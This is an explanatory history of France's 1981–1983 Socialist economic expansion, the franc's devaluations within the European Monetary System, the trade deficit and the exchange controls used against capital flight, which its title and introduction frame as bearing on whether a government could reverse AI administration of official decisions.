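# France's Socialist reversal of 1981–1983: how pressure on the franc ended an elected programme, and what it says about reversing AI administration

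## France in May 1981: the programme, the economy and the rules that bound the franc

François Mitterrand won the French presidency on 10 May 1981 with 51.8 per cent of the vote. He was the first Socialist president under the Fifth Republic, the constitution in force since 1958, and had campaigned on jobs, higher incomes for the poor and nationalising banks and large industrial groups. His government quickly increased spending, benefits, wages and public jobs (the expansion, or *relance*). Less than two years later, after three devaluations of the franc and heavy outflows of money, it completed a shift to restraint (the austerity turn, or *tournant de la rigueur*) to keep the franc in the European Monetary System (EMS). Under this arrangement, which dated from 1979, most European Community currencies stayed within narrow bands around agreed exchange rates.

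The episode is a standard case in arguments about how far pressure from financial markets can force an elected government to abandon its programme. It also bears on whether similar pressure would stop a government from ending AI administration. AI administration is the use of AI systems to make or largely determine official decisions such as benefit awards, tax assessments and permits.

### The economy the Socialists inherited

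French growth had been slowing and inflation accelerating since 1978, according to Citéco's *France's left-wing economic policy and the subsequent austerity turn*, a short history by the Paris economics museum. The second oil shock, the jump in crude prices around the Iranian revolution of 1979, then hit the weakened economy. Eloire and Dallery (2023), in *Analyser la politique économique à partir de facteurs sociaux*, studied the papers of Mitterrand's advisers and quote a finance ministry note on the economy in May 1981. Industrial output had fallen 3.6 per cent in a year, unemployment had risen by 280,000, and prices were still rising at 14 per cent a year.

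Unemployment was the main issue of the 1981 election. Tracol's *Le changement* (2011) reports that 1.695 million people were unemployed that year, or 7.2 per cent of the workforce, and that the rate among people under 25 was 17 per cent. The overall rate had stayed below 3 per cent until late 1974.

The economy's weak points were inflation and foreign trade, while the state's own accounts were in good order. Tracol gives budget deficits of 0.1 per cent of GDP in 1979 and 0.2 per cent in 1980, with public debt at 20.7 per cent of GDP. Debt left by the previous government was therefore not what drove money out of France after May 1981.

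French industry was heavily concentrated in textiles and steel, where world demand was slowing, and had little presence in electronics. Industrial investment grew by almost 10 per cent a year between 1968 and 1973, then shrank by about 2 per cent a year between 1974 and 1980, and industry lost 624,000 jobs between 1975 and 1980. These figures come from the Institut François Mitterrand's *Les années décisives* (2022), which adds that French factories relied so much on foreign machines and parts that any rise in output increased imports. The institute looks after Mitterrand's legacy, so it has some interest in showing that he inherited a weak economy. Eloire and Dallery, who have no such interest, also describe profits and investment falling from the mid-1970s.

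Conditions abroad made this worse. Paul Volcker, who became head of the US Federal Reserve in 1979, raised interest rates sharply to break American inflation. High US rates drew money into dollars, and the dollar rose from about 4 francs in mid-1980 to about 7 in June 1982. France paid for its oil in dollars, so even at an unchanged dollar price, a barrel cost about 75 per cent more in francs after those two years.

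French interest rates had been climbing too. They had risen alongside American rates since 1979 and peaked around the presidential election. Eloire and Dallery read the peak as a direct sign that investors feared a Socialist victory. That fear probably contributed, but the election cannot account for the whole climb.

### The *Projet*, the 110 Propositions and the party behind them

The Socialists had written down their economic ideas twice in the run-up to the vote, and the two texts differ on the currency.

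In its 380-page book *Pour la France des années 80* (1980), usually called the *Projet socialiste*, the Parti socialiste argued that full employment was possible and called for planning, a broad industrial base and measured protectionism. It also denounced the franc's membership of the EMS. Eloire and Dallery recount that the drafters had foreseen the external constraint, the limit that trade deficits and the need for foreign finance place on domestic policy. They planned to loosen it with industrial measures to win back the home market and with a devaluation, which they expected to take the franc out of the EMS at least for a time.

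The 110 Propositions for France, the election programme of early 1981, turned the principles into promises. Mitterrand would create 210,000 public and community jobs, nationalise nine industrial groups and most of the banks, raise the minimum wage and move towards a 35-hour week. Proposition 82, in the copy published online by the Institut François Mitterrand (2020), offered a full pension to men from 60 and to women from 55. Proposition 20 promised to defend the franc against speculation and to bring foreign trade down to 20 per cent of GDP by 1990. The programme did not propose devaluing the franc or leaving the EMS.

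So the party kept the expansion but dropped the exchange-rate policy it had earlier thought the expansion would need. Eloire and Dallery attribute this to disagreement within the party. At the Metz congress of April 1979, Mitterrand had defeated a challenge from Michel Rocard, whose supporters accepted the market economy and wanted what they called rigour in economic matters. Mitterrand won with the help of CERES, Jean-Pierre Chevènement's left-wing faction, which like him spoke of a break with capitalism. A small team around Pierre Bérégovoy then wrote the Propositions in a tone the whole party could accept.

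The practical disagreement was narrower than it sounded in the speeches at Metz. François Stasse, an economist who worked for Rocard before joining Mitterrand's staff, said at the 2011 round table reported by Tracol that the two camps differed over how far to raise benefits and the minimum wage. Mitterrand's circle thought the world economy would soon grow fast enough for France to afford large increases without harming its foreign accounts. Rocard's economists thought the increases might damage those accounts and force an abrupt halt. Most forecasters at the time agreed with Mitterrand's circle about the world economy, because they expected US monetary policy to ease and a recovery to arrive in 1982.

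Competition with the Communists also encouraged large promises and left little room for caution about the balance of payments. The outline of the programme dated from the early 1970s, when the Socialists had allied with the Communists and hoped to overtake them. According to Stasse, Mitterrand wanted to beat the Communists by showing that Socialists could deliver at least as much social policy.

Before the second round, Mitterrand ruled out devaluing the franc immediately after the election, arguing that it would reward speculators and hurt people on low incomes. The Institut François Mitterrand, which reports this decision, also says that everyone agreed a devaluation was inevitable. Holders of francs could see this too.

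### How the European Monetary System worked

A country's trade balance is the value of its goods exports minus the value of its goods imports. The current account adds services such as tourism and shipping, income such as interest and dividends, and transfers such as the wages that foreign workers send home. A country with a current account deficit pays out more than it receives, and has to cover the gap by borrowing abroad, selling assets to foreigners or running down its foreign-exchange reserves, the foreign money and gold that its central bank can sell to support the currency.

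Devaluation lowers a currency's official exchange rate against other currencies. Imports become more expensive at once. Exports become cheaper for foreign buyers, but those buyers take months to respond. Exchange controls are legal limits on buying foreign currency and moving money abroad. According to *Evaluation of the monetary integration process within the European Monetary System* (Galy 1985), a Banque de France study, France already had such controls before the EMS began and tightened them after May 1981.

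The European Council (1978), the meeting of the Community's heads of government, set the rules of the EMS in a resolution adopted in Brussels on 5 December 1978. Each member currency had a central rate in ECU, a unit of account based on a basket of Community currencies. These central rates determined an agreed rate for each pair of currencies, and the market rate could move up to 2.25 per cent to either side of it. Italy took the option of wider margins of 6 per cent.

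Suppose the agreed rate is 2.40 francs to the German mark, so the band runs from about 2.35 to 2.45. If traders sell francs until a mark costs 2.45, both central banks must buy francs with marks for as long as the selling lasts. This obligation is harder for France to meet, because the Banque de France has to take its marks from reserves or borrow them, whereas the Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, can create the marks it sells.

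The resolution let central banks borrow unlimited amounts from one another for a short time through the Very Short-Term Facility. Repayment was due 45 days after the end of the month in which the central bank intervened, so it had between six and eleven weeks to repay, and it could extend a limited part of the debt by three months. Longer credit of 25 billion ECU was also available, 14 billion of it short-term and 11 billion medium-term. The arrangement suited a currency under a passing attack, but if the market had good reason to expect a currency to fall, borrowing only postponed the cost of defending it by a few months.

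France's inflation was such a reason. If prices rise 14 per cent in France and, say, 6 per cent in a neighbouring country while the exchange rate stays the same, French goods become about 7.5 per cent more expensive relative to the neighbour's in a year. Exchange-rate movements within a 2.25 per cent band cannot offset that for long.

The system's remedy was a realignment, a negotiated change of the agreed rates in which some currencies go down and others go up. Galy counted seven realignments in the first six years and described the EMS as a system of fixed but adjustable rates. But under the resolution, all participating countries had to agree to any change of central rates, in a procedure that also included the European Commission. A French government could ask for a devaluation of a given size, but had to bargain for it, above all with West Germany. The bargaining could extend to French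 domestic policy, because partners who feared being undercut by a cheaper franc could ask what Paris would do about its inflation.

The dependence on Germany was deliberate. In the 1977 talks that led towards the EMS, France had seen closer monetary cooperation as a way to get German help in steadying the franc against the mark, according to *Le système monétaire européen* (2013) by CVCE, a research centre on European integration.

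A member could also leave the bands and let its currency float, with the market setting the rate. France had already floated the franc twice, in 1974 and 1976, when governments of the right pulled it out of the "snake", the looser arrangement that preceded the EMS. And because the EMS covered only European currencies, the franc already floated against the dollar.

### The people

| Person | Role between 1981 and 1984 |
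|---|---|
| François Mitterrand | President from 21 May 1981. Distrusted economists and their forecasts. |
| Pierre Mauroy | Prime minister until July 1984. Came from the party's northern, trade-union wing and had backed Rocard at Metz. |
| Jacques Delors | Minister of the economy and finance. Doubted the expansion early and in public. |
| Laurent Fabius | Budget minister in 1981, prime minister from July 1984. |
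| Pierre Bérégovoy | Head of the president's staff, then minister of social affairs, then finance minister from July 1984. |
| Jean-Pierre Chevènement | Leader of CERES. Minister of research and later of industry. |
| Michel Rocard | Minister for planning, and Mitterrand's main rival in the party. |
| Michel Camdessus | Civil servant. Head of the Treasury, the finance ministry department in charge of the currency and state borrowing, from 1982. Later ran the International Monetary Fund. |

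### Timeline, May 1981 to July 1984

In *The Neoliberal Turn that Never Was*, Fulla (2023) uses government archives to argue that policy changed gradually between late 1981 and the change of prime minister in July 1984, not in a few days in March 1983, as many people remember it. The early entries below support that view, especially the spending freeze of October 1981, when the government was five months old.

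| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May 1981 | Mitterrand defeats the sitting president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. |
| 21 May 1981 | Mitterrand takes office and appoints Mauroy. |
| June 1981 | The first measures of the expansion take effect. The Socialists win 269 of the 491 seats in the National Assembly. |
| 8 July 1981 | Mauroy sets out the government's policy to the Assembly and already speaks up for rigour. |
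| October 1981 | First devaluation, on the 4th. Delors obtains a freeze on 15 billion francs of spending. |
| November 1981 | Delors calls publicly for a pause in reforms, to the anger of Mitterrand and Mauroy. |
| February 1982 | Parliament's nationalisation law comes into force. |
| June 1982 | Mitterrand announces a "second phase" on the 9th. The second devaluation follows, with a first austerity plan and a temporary freeze on prices and wages. |
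| 21 March 1983 | EMS members agree the third devaluation in Brussels. |
| 23 March 1983 | Mitterrand publicly endorses austerity and keeps the franc in the EMS. |
| 25 March 1983 | Delors presents ten measures meant to cut domestic demand by 65 billion francs. |
| July 1984 | Mauroy resigns. Fabius becomes prime minister and Bérégovoy takes over the finance ministry. |

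## The 1981 expansion and how it widened the trade deficit

According to Eloire and Dallery, the Mauroy government immediately raised the minimum wage and benefits and hired more public workers, then introduced most of its other measures over the next year or so.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Minimum wage | Up 8 per cent |
| Minimum social benefits | Up 25 per cent |
| Public hiring | 170,000 new civil servants |
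| Working week | From 40 hours to 39 |
| Paid leave | From four weeks to five |
| Retirement | Age lowered from 65 to 60 |
| Taxation | A new tax on large fortunes |
| Nationalisation | Industrial groups such as Thomson (electronics), Saint-Gobain (glass) and Usinor (steel), and much of the banking sector |

The hiring and the cut in hours both fell short of the 110 Propositions. Higher benefits and minimum wages raised consumption quickly because they went to people who spend most of what they receive. The shorter week and the extra leave mainly raised employers' costs. If weekly pay stays the same, cutting the week from 40 hours to 39 raises the cost of an hour of work by 2.6 per cent, and the fifth week of leave adds about 2 per cent.

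Nationalisation itself added little to demand, because it moved ownership from shareholders to the state in return for compensation. But the state then had to put money into the companies. INSEE, the national statistics office, reported in its economic outlook of April 1983 that these capital injections came to 7.9 billion francs in 1982, with 12.3 billion budgeted for 1983.

### How large the expansion was

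The economic historian Jean-Charles Asselain called the 1981 policy a "midget" expansion (*relance naine*). According to Fulla, he was comparing it with the 1975 stimulus under Jacques Chirac, then prime minister of a right-wing government. Chirac's measures cost about 2 per cent of GDP, compared with about 1 per cent for those of 1981. Fulla adds that the government before the Socialists had already begun to loosen policy in late 1980, with the election in mind.

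A more detailed count makes the difference smaller. In *Comparaison des relances françaises de 1975 et 1981-1982* (1985), Fonteneau and Gubian, who worked at the Paris economic research institute OFCE, added up the cost of each measure before any effect on the economy. They put the total at 1.7 per cent of GDP for 1981–82 and 2.3 per cent for 1975–76. Both figures leave out subsidised loans and postponed taxes, which would raise the 1975–76 figure to 3.5 per cent. The 1 per cent estimate covers the measures of 1981 and the 1.7 per cent covers two years, which probably explains most of the gap between them. The former OFCE economist Pierre-Alain Muet gave the same figures for the two French programmes in a 2022 interview with Alternatives Economiques, *En 1981 la gauche ne pouvait pas revenir au pouvoir sans appliquer*, and said West Germany's stimulus under Helmut Schmidt in 1979–80 came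 to 2.2 per cent.

The 1981 expansion was about three-quarters the size of Chirac's, so "midget" understates its size. It was also larger than the finance ministry's forecasters had advised. On the day Mitterrand took office, the head of the forecasting department told Delors in a note that a stimulus of around 0.75 per cent of national product would help growth without damaging foreign trade too much. Fulla, who found the note, says the government followed this advice, but that is hard to reconcile with a stimulus counted at 1.7 per cent, or even 1 per cent.

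The 1981 expansion differed from the 1975 stimulus mainly because much of its spending was permanent. In 1975, Chirac's government paid families a single bonus of 250 francs per child and told ministries they would lose any public works money they had not committed by 31 March 1976, so the stimulus ended by itself. Mauroy's government hired permanent staff, raised benefits permanently and took on companies that needed capital every year. Fonteneau and Gubian conclude that this spending was very hard to reverse. If the world recovery expected for 1982 failed to arrive, the government could not just let the measures lapse.

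### Growth, jobs, inflation and the budget

The expansion raised growth. The figures below, in per cent per year, are Eloire and Dallery's calculations from the European Commission's database. Volume means the quantity of goods and services, excluding the effect of price changes.

| | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: GDP | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| France: import volume | −1.4 | 3.6 | −2.7 |
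| France: export volume | 4.9 | −1.1 | 4.7 |
| West Germany: GDP | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| West Germany: import volume | −3.0 | −0.8 | 2.7 |
| West Germany: export volume | 7.2 | 3.7 | −0.5 |
| United States: GDP | 2.5 | −1.8 | 4.6 |
| United States: import volume | 2.6 | −1.3 | 12.6 |

In 1982 France grew 2.9 percentage points faster than West Germany and 4.3 points faster than the United States. Eloire and Dallery use these gaps as a rough measure of what the expansion achieved. The gaps probably overstate it, since the other countries were holding their economies back. Fonteneau and Gubian ran the 1975 measures through OFCE's model of the French economy and found that those measures raised GDP by 1.2 per cent. If the 1981–82 measures worked equally well per franc, they added a little under 1 per cent.

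Unemployment kept rising, but much more slowly than elsewhere. INSEE figures show that in the year to March 1983 the number of unemployed rose 2.7 per cent in France, 12.6 per cent in Britain, 15.2 per cent in the United States and 32 per cent in West Germany. France then had just over 2 million people out of work. This was a weak result for a president elected on jobs, and his officials had expected it. In their note of May 1981, the forecasters warned that the usual tools could not reduce unemployment substantially. A week later Henri Guillaume, an adviser to Mauroy, wrote that raising benefits would do nothing for employment.

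The shorter week created few industrial jobs because firms made up for the lost hour by getting more out of the remaining ones. Output per hour in manufacturing jumped 4.9 per cent in 1982, which INSEE attributed to the move to 39 hours.

Inflation was already 14 per cent when Mitterrand took office, although De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry (1995), in *The Political Economy of French Economic Policy and the Transition to EMU*, list that rate among the results of the expansion. The expansion probably kept French inflation high while it fell abroad. Average inflation in the industrial countries fell from 13 per cent in 1980 to 8 per cent in 1982. French prices rose by 6 per cent in the first half of 1982, and the rise slowed to 3.4 per cent in the second half only with the help of the price freeze. In March 1983 the French rate was 8.9 per cent over twelve months, against 3.5 per cent in both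 West Germany and the United States.

Rising wages were part of the reason. Hourly pay rose 15.6 per cent in 1982, partly because people worked fewer hours for the same pay. Even after productivity gains, labour costs per unit of output rose 11.4 per cent. Because the EMS bands limited how far the franc could fall, this made French goods more expensive abroad.

The public accounts went from near balance in 1980 to a deficit, though not a large one. Public spending grew by 5.9 per cent in real terms in 1981 and 5.6 per cent in 1982. According to INSEE, the government kept public borrowing in 1982 within its own ceiling of 3 per cent of GDP. It did so only by cancelling 10.8 billion francs of spending when the franc was devalued and saving another 3.5 billion through the freeze on prices and incomes.

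Fulla's article puts the public "deficit" at roughly 30 per cent of GDP. This must refer to the debt, the total the state owed, because a deficit of that size would have been ten times INSEE's figure, and Fulla's own notes describe French public debt as extremely low by international standards. Even as a debt figure, it looks high for these years. Debt stood at 20.7 per cent of GDP in 1980. Three years of borrowing at the 3 per cent ceiling would have taken it to just under 30 per cent only if GDP in francs had not grown, but inflation was raising GDP in francs by around a tenth a year.

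### From higher demand to a larger deficit

*1983 : le « tournant » en question* (Galeazzi and Duchaussoy, 2011), a short study for a foundation close to the Socialists, puts French imports at 24.1 per cent of GDP. Part of any increase in French spending therefore went abroad, either directly, when a family with a higher benefit bought a foreign television, or indirectly, when a French factory met new orders with German machines, imported parts and imported oil.

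Little of this showed in 1981. Jérôme Vignon, an adviser to Delors, collected the quarterly figures for the government that November, and Eloire and Dallery found the table in Mitterrand's archives. Household consumption had risen 1.3 per cent in the second quarter and 1.1 per cent in the third. Imports had risen 1.8 per cent and 0.1 per cent in the same quarters, and were still slightly lower than a year earlier. Factories were running at about their normal rate, so French industry seemed able to meet the extra demand. But Vignon warned that trade with the United States, Japan and the strong-currency European countries was getting worse.

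The rise in imports came in 1982, when their volume grew 3.6 per cent. *L'économie française en 1981 et 1982*, an OFCE econometric study (Charpin, Bûcher and colleagues, 1983), found that higher domestic demand affected the external balance more directly than in the past. This finding fits the industrial weaknesses the Socialists had inherited.

Exports were falling at the same time. INSEE's index of foreign demand for the kinds of manufactured goods France sold (1980 = 100) dropped from 102.1 in the first quarter of 1982 to 96.6 in the last. Developing countries with large debts were cutting their imports, oil producers were earning less, and the American recovery forecast for the second half of the year did not happen.

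In 1975 many governments were expanding their economies together, so each country's higher imports supported its partners' exports. In 1982, by contrast, France's partners were restraining demand to bring down inflation while France was stimulating it. De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry make the same point. Even the better conditions of 1975 did not protect the franc for long, and it had to leave the snake in 1976.

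Still, the world slump explains only part of the wider deficit. World trade shrank by 2 per cent in 1982 and French exports by 1.1 per cent, so France did no worse than average. But West German exports grew by 3.7 per cent that year. Some of them went to France, whose trade deficit with West Germany widened from 23.2 billion francs to 39.1 billion. West Germany sold France cars and machines rather than oil, so most of the increase must have come from strong French demand, the lower prices of German goods relative to French ones, and the higher franc price of the mark.

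### Income and price elasticities

Economists describe these reactions with elasticities. The income elasticity of imports is the percentage by which import volume rises when a country's GDP rises by 1 per cent. The price elasticity is the percentage by which import volume falls when imports become 1 per cent more expensive relative to domestic goods. Exports have the same two elasticities, with foreign incomes and foreign buyers in place of domestic ones.

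Price elasticities determine whether a devaluation improves the trade balance. Take a country whose exports and imports are both worth V, and suppose that devaluation makes foreign currency more expensive by a proportion d. If sellers keep their prices unchanged in their own currencies, the trade balance changes by about

V × d × (price elasticity of exports + price elasticity of imports − 1).

The first two terms in the bracket are the gains from exporting more and importing less. The "− 1" is the extra cost of the imports the country was already buying. The balance improves only if the two elasticities add up to more than 1, which is the Marshall–Lerner condition.

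Charles, Dallery and Marie (2022) estimated these elasticities for France in *The slowing of growth in France*. Eloire and Dallery report that, in those results, the condition did not hold between 1961 and 1993 and the income elasticities were much higher than the price elasticities. French imports depended mainly on French growth, and French exports mainly on growth abroad. Charles and colleagues also found that the income elasticity of French imports rose substantially as European integration advanced. Thomas Dallery co-wrote both papers, so the estimates are not independent support for the argument he and Eloire base on them.

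In a made-up example, a country exports 100 billion francs' worth of goods and services and imports the same amount. Exports and imports each have a price elasticity of 0.4 and an income elasticity of 2.

- **A 10 per cent devaluation.** Exports rise by 4 per cent to 104 billion. Import volume falls by 4 per cent, but every unit costs 10 per cent more, so the bill is 96 × 1.1 = 105.6 billion. The devaluation has produced a deficit of 1.6 billion. With price elasticities of 0.6 each, it would have produced a surplus of 2.6 billion.
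- **Faster growth than abroad.** The country grows by 2.5 per cent while its partners shrink by 0.5 per cent. Imports rise by 5 per cent to 105 billion and exports fall by 1 per cent to 99 billion. The deficit is 6 billion.
- **Equal growth.** If the partners also grow by 2.5 per cent, exports reach 105 billion and trade stays in balance.

These are the effects once buyers have had time to adjust.

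With such elasticities, a country cannot grow faster than its partners for long without a widening deficit. The economist Anthony Thirlwall turned this into a rule that the growth rate which keeps trade in balance is roughly export growth divided by the income elasticity of imports. Charles and colleagues apply the rule to France. With exports falling by 1.1 per cent and an elasticity of 2, French GDP would have had to shrink by about 0.5 per cent in 1982 to keep trade in balance, which is close to what happened in West Germany. The rule is meant for long periods and fits single years badly. In 1983 French GDP grew by 1.2 per cent while imports fell, because the growth came from exports rather than domestic spending.

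The 1981 expansion can hardly account for more than a fraction of the 1982 trade deficit, which was 102 billion francs. Fonteneau and Gubian's simulation of the 1975 stimulus gives a rough yardstick. With everything else unchanged, measures worth 2.3 per cent of GDP worsened the trade balance by about 0.75 per cent of GDP. In the same proportion, the 1981 expansion, worth 1.7 per cent of GDP, would have worsened it by about 0.55 per cent, or some 20 billion francs in an economy of around 3,600 billion. Charpin and colleagues found that more of each extra franc now went on imports, which suggests that the true figure was higher.

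### The dollar and the oil bill

France's energy purchases were worth more than a fifth of its exports, and Galeazzi and Duchaussoy estimated that each one-dollar rise in the oil price cost the country 5 billion francs. A stronger dollar also raised the oil bill. As a rule of thumb, INSEE assumed that a 10 per cent rise in the dollar worsened the external balance by 7 billion francs in the following quarter.

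On INSEE's quarterly averages, the dollar rose 25 per cent, from 5.65 francs at the end of 1981 to 7.07 at the end of 1982. If the rise had come all at once, the rule implies a loss of more than 17 billion francs in a single quarter, nearly as much as the 1975 yardstick gives for the expansion's cost over a whole year. Because the rise was gradual, the actual loss in any one quarter was probably smaller.

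American interest rates were only partly responsible for the franc's fall against the dollar. Over those twelve months the mark rose 12 per cent against the franc, from 2.52 francs to 2.83, while the dollar rose only about 11 per cent against the mark. Roughly half of the franc's fall against the dollar therefore came from a general rise of the dollar, which hurt every oil importer in Europe. The other half came from the franc's own weakness, including the devaluation of June 1982, and French inflation and policy contributed a good deal to that weakness.

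Oil alone cannot explain why 1982 was a record year either. Galeazzi and Duchaussoy give the figures for three years, in billions of francs.

| | 1982 | 1983 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net energy bill | 178 | 169 | 187 |
| Trade deficit | 102 | 62.5 | 35.9 |

France paid more for energy in 1984 than in 1982, but its trade deficit was about a third as large because the balance on the rest of its trade had improved. Growth had resumed abroad, and austerity had slowed growth in France.

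### The deficit in money and the deficit in volume

Eloire and Dallery argue that Mitterrand's pro-austerity advisers made the trade deficit look worse than it was by measuring it in current francs, and that a different indicator would have caused much less alarm. In current francs, 1982 was the worst year on record, but the deterioration was much milder after adjusting for price changes. Import prices had risen faster than export prices, partly because each devaluation made imports more expensive before trade volumes could adjust.

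Measured by volume, France's exports were slightly higher relative to its imports in 1982 than in 1980, so the picture of a country on a spending spree with foreign goods is mostly wrong. Exports and imports were each a little under a quarter of GDP. In 1981 export volumes rose by 4.9 per cent and import volumes fell by 1.4 per cent, which improved the balance in volume by around 1.4 per cent of GDP. In 1982 exports fell and imports rose, which worsened it by about 1.1 per cent of GDP. In money terms, the deficit stayed level in 1981 and jumped in 1982.

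Trade figures measured by volume do not show how the franc's fall against the dollar made imports harder to pay for. Suppose a French firm sold a machine abroad for 100,000 francs. At the exchange rate of late 1981, the sale brought in about 17,700 dollars, enough for some 520 barrels of oil at 34 dollars each. A year later it brought in about 14,100 dollars, enough for 416 barrels. If France still needed 520 barrels, it had to find roughly another 3,500 dollars by borrowing or drawing on its reserves, even though the volume of trade had not changed.

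According to INSEE, the nation's financing requirement, the amount that households, firms and the state together had to obtain from abroad, rose from 44 billion francs in 1981 to 105 billion in 1982. INSEE warned that if the requirement stayed at that level, the cost of the debt would become very hard to bear within a few years. There is reason to be cautious about the warning, because INSEE belonged to the finance ministry and was using the figure to justify the austerity plan of a month earlier. But there is little reason to doubt the figure, which other accounts support. Galeazzi and Duchaussoy describe the current account deficit as tripling between 1981 and 1982, and de Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry put it at more than 2 per cent of GDP.

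The volume figures are the better guide to how much the government needed to cut French spending. They also give some reason to think that the deficit would shrink once export markets recovered. In 1983 exports grew by 4.7 per cent and imports fell by 2.7 per cent, and on Eloire and Dallery's series, which includes services such as tourism, trade was almost back in balance. But part of that improvement came from the austerity of June 1982, which they accept had slowed the economy. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the deficit would have closed without austerity, and whether France could have waited for the world recovery is a separate question.

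The advisers were right to watch the money figures, because these measured how much foreign currency France had to find. France needed dollars and marks immediately to pay for the oil and machines it imported in 1982, and could not wait for the trade balance to improve in 1983 or 1984. It had to get them from lenders and investors who could already see that the franc might fall again.

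## How money left France despite exchange controls

France needed foreign currency both to buy oil and machines and to supply everyone who wanted to get out of francs. Capital flight, the movement of money out of a currency or country by holders who expect a loss from devaluation, taxes or politics, started on the first trading day after the election. NZPA-Reuter's *French franc falls* reported from London that the franc fell sharply, did not steady until late afternoon, and pulled the other EMS currencies down with it as funds switched into dollars.

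The authorities tightened exchange controls that month and again in 1982 and 1983. The controls slowed the outflow and made it more expensive but did not stop it.

### Who could move money, and how

Firms that traded abroad had the simplest method, because they had to exchange currencies anyway and had some choice about when. If they expected the franc to fall, they could hold fewer francs by paying foreign bills early and collecting foreign income late, a practice economists call leads and lags. Suppose a French importer owes a German supplier 100,000 marks, due in three months. At 2.40 francs to the mark, the debt costs 240,000 francs today. If the mark rises by 8 per cent before the payment date, the debt will cost 259,200 francs, so the importer saves 19,200 francs by paying now. A French exporter who is owed marks gains in the same way by collecting late. Mathis (1981), in *L'évolution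 des mouvements de capitaux à court terme*, studied French short-term flows between 1967 and 1978 and attributed the key role in them to importers and exporters.

Small changes in the timing of trade payments moved large sums. French imports came to roughly 870 billion francs in 1982, and foreign suppliers invoiced about 60 per cent of them in currencies other than the franc. Importers therefore needed about 10 billion francs' worth of foreign currency a week, or about $1.5 billion. If they had all paid three or four weeks early, they would have used up as much foreign currency as France's official reserves lost in all of 1982.

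Galy (1986), a Banque de France official, estimated in *The role of capital controls in France's economic policy* that importers free to buy currency six months ahead could, at worst, bring forward payments worth nearly half a quarter's imports in a crisis. On 1982 figures, that would be around 100 billion francs, about as much as that year's trade deficit.

Firms can only do this once. An importer who has already paid the next three months' bills has nothing left to pay early and needs no foreign currency until new bills fall due. Much of the money therefore came back after each devaluation.

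Importers could also protect themselves without paying early, by buying marks forward. In a forward contract, a bank agrees today on the price of marks that it will deliver in, say, three months. The bank usually covers its risk by buying the marks immediately, so it sells francs on the day of the contract, which puts the same pressure on the franc as an early payment.

French rules let non-residents convert lawfully acquired francs whenever they liked, and foreign owners of French shares or companies could sell them and take the proceeds home. The government could hardly withdraw this right, because foreign suppliers would not accept payment in francs they could not exchange.

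French savers could buy foreign shares and bonds, and French companies could make direct investments by buying or setting up businesses abroad. On Galy's figures, 0.6 billion francs more direct investment entered France than left it in 1980. Net outflows followed, of 11.9 billion in 1981, 9.8 billion in 1982 and 1.6 billion in 1983. Fear of nationalisation and higher taxes may explain the swing to outflows in 1981, but a few large takeovers could also have produced it.

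Some savers had probably moved money abroad before the rules changed. Galy suspected that residents had put an excessive share of their wealth into foreign assets, legally while they expected controls and illegally once the controls were in place. If so, the prospect of controls caused some of the outflow that the controls were meant to prevent.

Households had smaller amounts to move but many ways to do it. They could spend more on foreign travel, send money to relatives or to children studying abroad, or carry banknotes across the border. Nobody recorded the banknotes, so they appear, if at all, in the balancing item that statisticians add to make the balance of payments sum to zero.

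### The controls of May 1981 to March 1983

Ministers could tighten exchange controls without Parliament's approval. A law of December 1966 had freed financial dealings with other countries in principle, but it allowed the government to restore controls by decree, as ministers did after the unrest of May 1968. France's treaty commitments on trade payments and on investment within the European Community limited what a decree could do.

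All payments abroad had to go through a few authorised banks, which checked that each payment was lawful. *Financial Restraints and Liberalization in Postwar Europe* (Wyplosz, 1999) reports that French banks generally complied, while German banks had opposed their own country's controls. The restrictions fell mainly on residents of France, since the franc had to stay convertible for everyone else.

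| Who | Main rules | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Exporters | Bring foreign earnings home and sell them for francs quickly, at times as soon as the goods shipped | Invoice in francs and give foreign customers longer to pay, within limits |
| Importers | Pay through an authorised bank, with tight limits on early purchases of currency and on forward cover | Ask the foreign supplier to invoice in francs |
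| Savers | Buy foreign securities only with currency from a separate market, the *devise-titre* | Pay the higher price on that market |
| Companies investing abroad | Obtain authorisation outside the European Community, and sometimes borrow part of the money abroad | Invest within the Community |
| Banks | Make no franc loans to non-residents, and hold no extra foreign currency without permission | Deal in foreign currencies for non-residents |
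| Households | Hold no foreign bank account, and stay within limits on travel money and transfers | Break the rules with cash |

The rule in force until April 1986 gave exporters eight days to sell their foreign-currency earnings. The requirement to sell when the goods shipped was even stricter, because exporters had to give up the currency before the customer had paid. It directly restricted the "lag" in leads and lags, which is exporters' practice of delaying the conversion of foreign earnings into francs.

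The *devise-titre* market, set up in 1981, separated the currency used to buy foreign securities from the ordinary exchange market. A French saver who wanted dollars for American shares now had to buy them from another French resident who was selling foreign securities. Because each purchase needed a matching sale, savers as a group could not add to their foreign holdings by drawing on the reserves. When more of them wanted to buy than to sell, the price of this currency rose. If an ordinary dollar cost 6 francs and a *devise-titre* dollar 7, the buyer paid a 17 per cent premium, and would lose some of it if the premium had shrunk by the time of sale.

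The franc fell to the bottom of its EMS band in mid-March 1982, according to the *Fifty-Third Annual Report* (1983) of the Bank for International Settlements, the central banks' bank in Basel. It recovered somewhat after France raised interest rates and tightened exchange controls again that spring, but it was back under pressure by early June.

The controls were at their strictest in March 1983, after the third devaluation. Drumetz, in *France's experience of exchange controls and liberalisation*, lists new rules against leads and lags, a ban on all forward exchange deals by importers and exporters, and drastic cuts in travel allowances. The ban on forward deals probably had exceptions, because Galy's survey of the rules gives one month as the shortest forward cover importers were ever allowed.

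Travellers could take only 2,000 francs abroad per person per year and had to buy a document that recorded the amounts. They could not use credit cards outside France. Wyplosz converts the allowance to about $270, while *The Battle for the Franc* (Painton, Bonfante and Sancton, 1983), a Time magazine article, gives $285.

### The euro-franc market

A foreign trader who owns no francs can still bet against the currency. The trader borrows francs, sells them for marks, waits for the devaluation, and buys back enough francs to repay the loan. The profit is the exchange-rate gain minus interest. A forward sale of francs has the same effect, because the bank that agrees to buy them covers itself by selling francs at once.

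France could not forbid foreigners to do this, but it could stop French banks from providing the francs. The controls barred residents from lending francs to non-residents or buying francs forward from them. Foreigners therefore had to use the euro-franc market, which consisted of franc deposits and loans held outside France, beyond the reach of French exchange controls. (The name is unrelated to the later European currency.) London was a main centre of this market.

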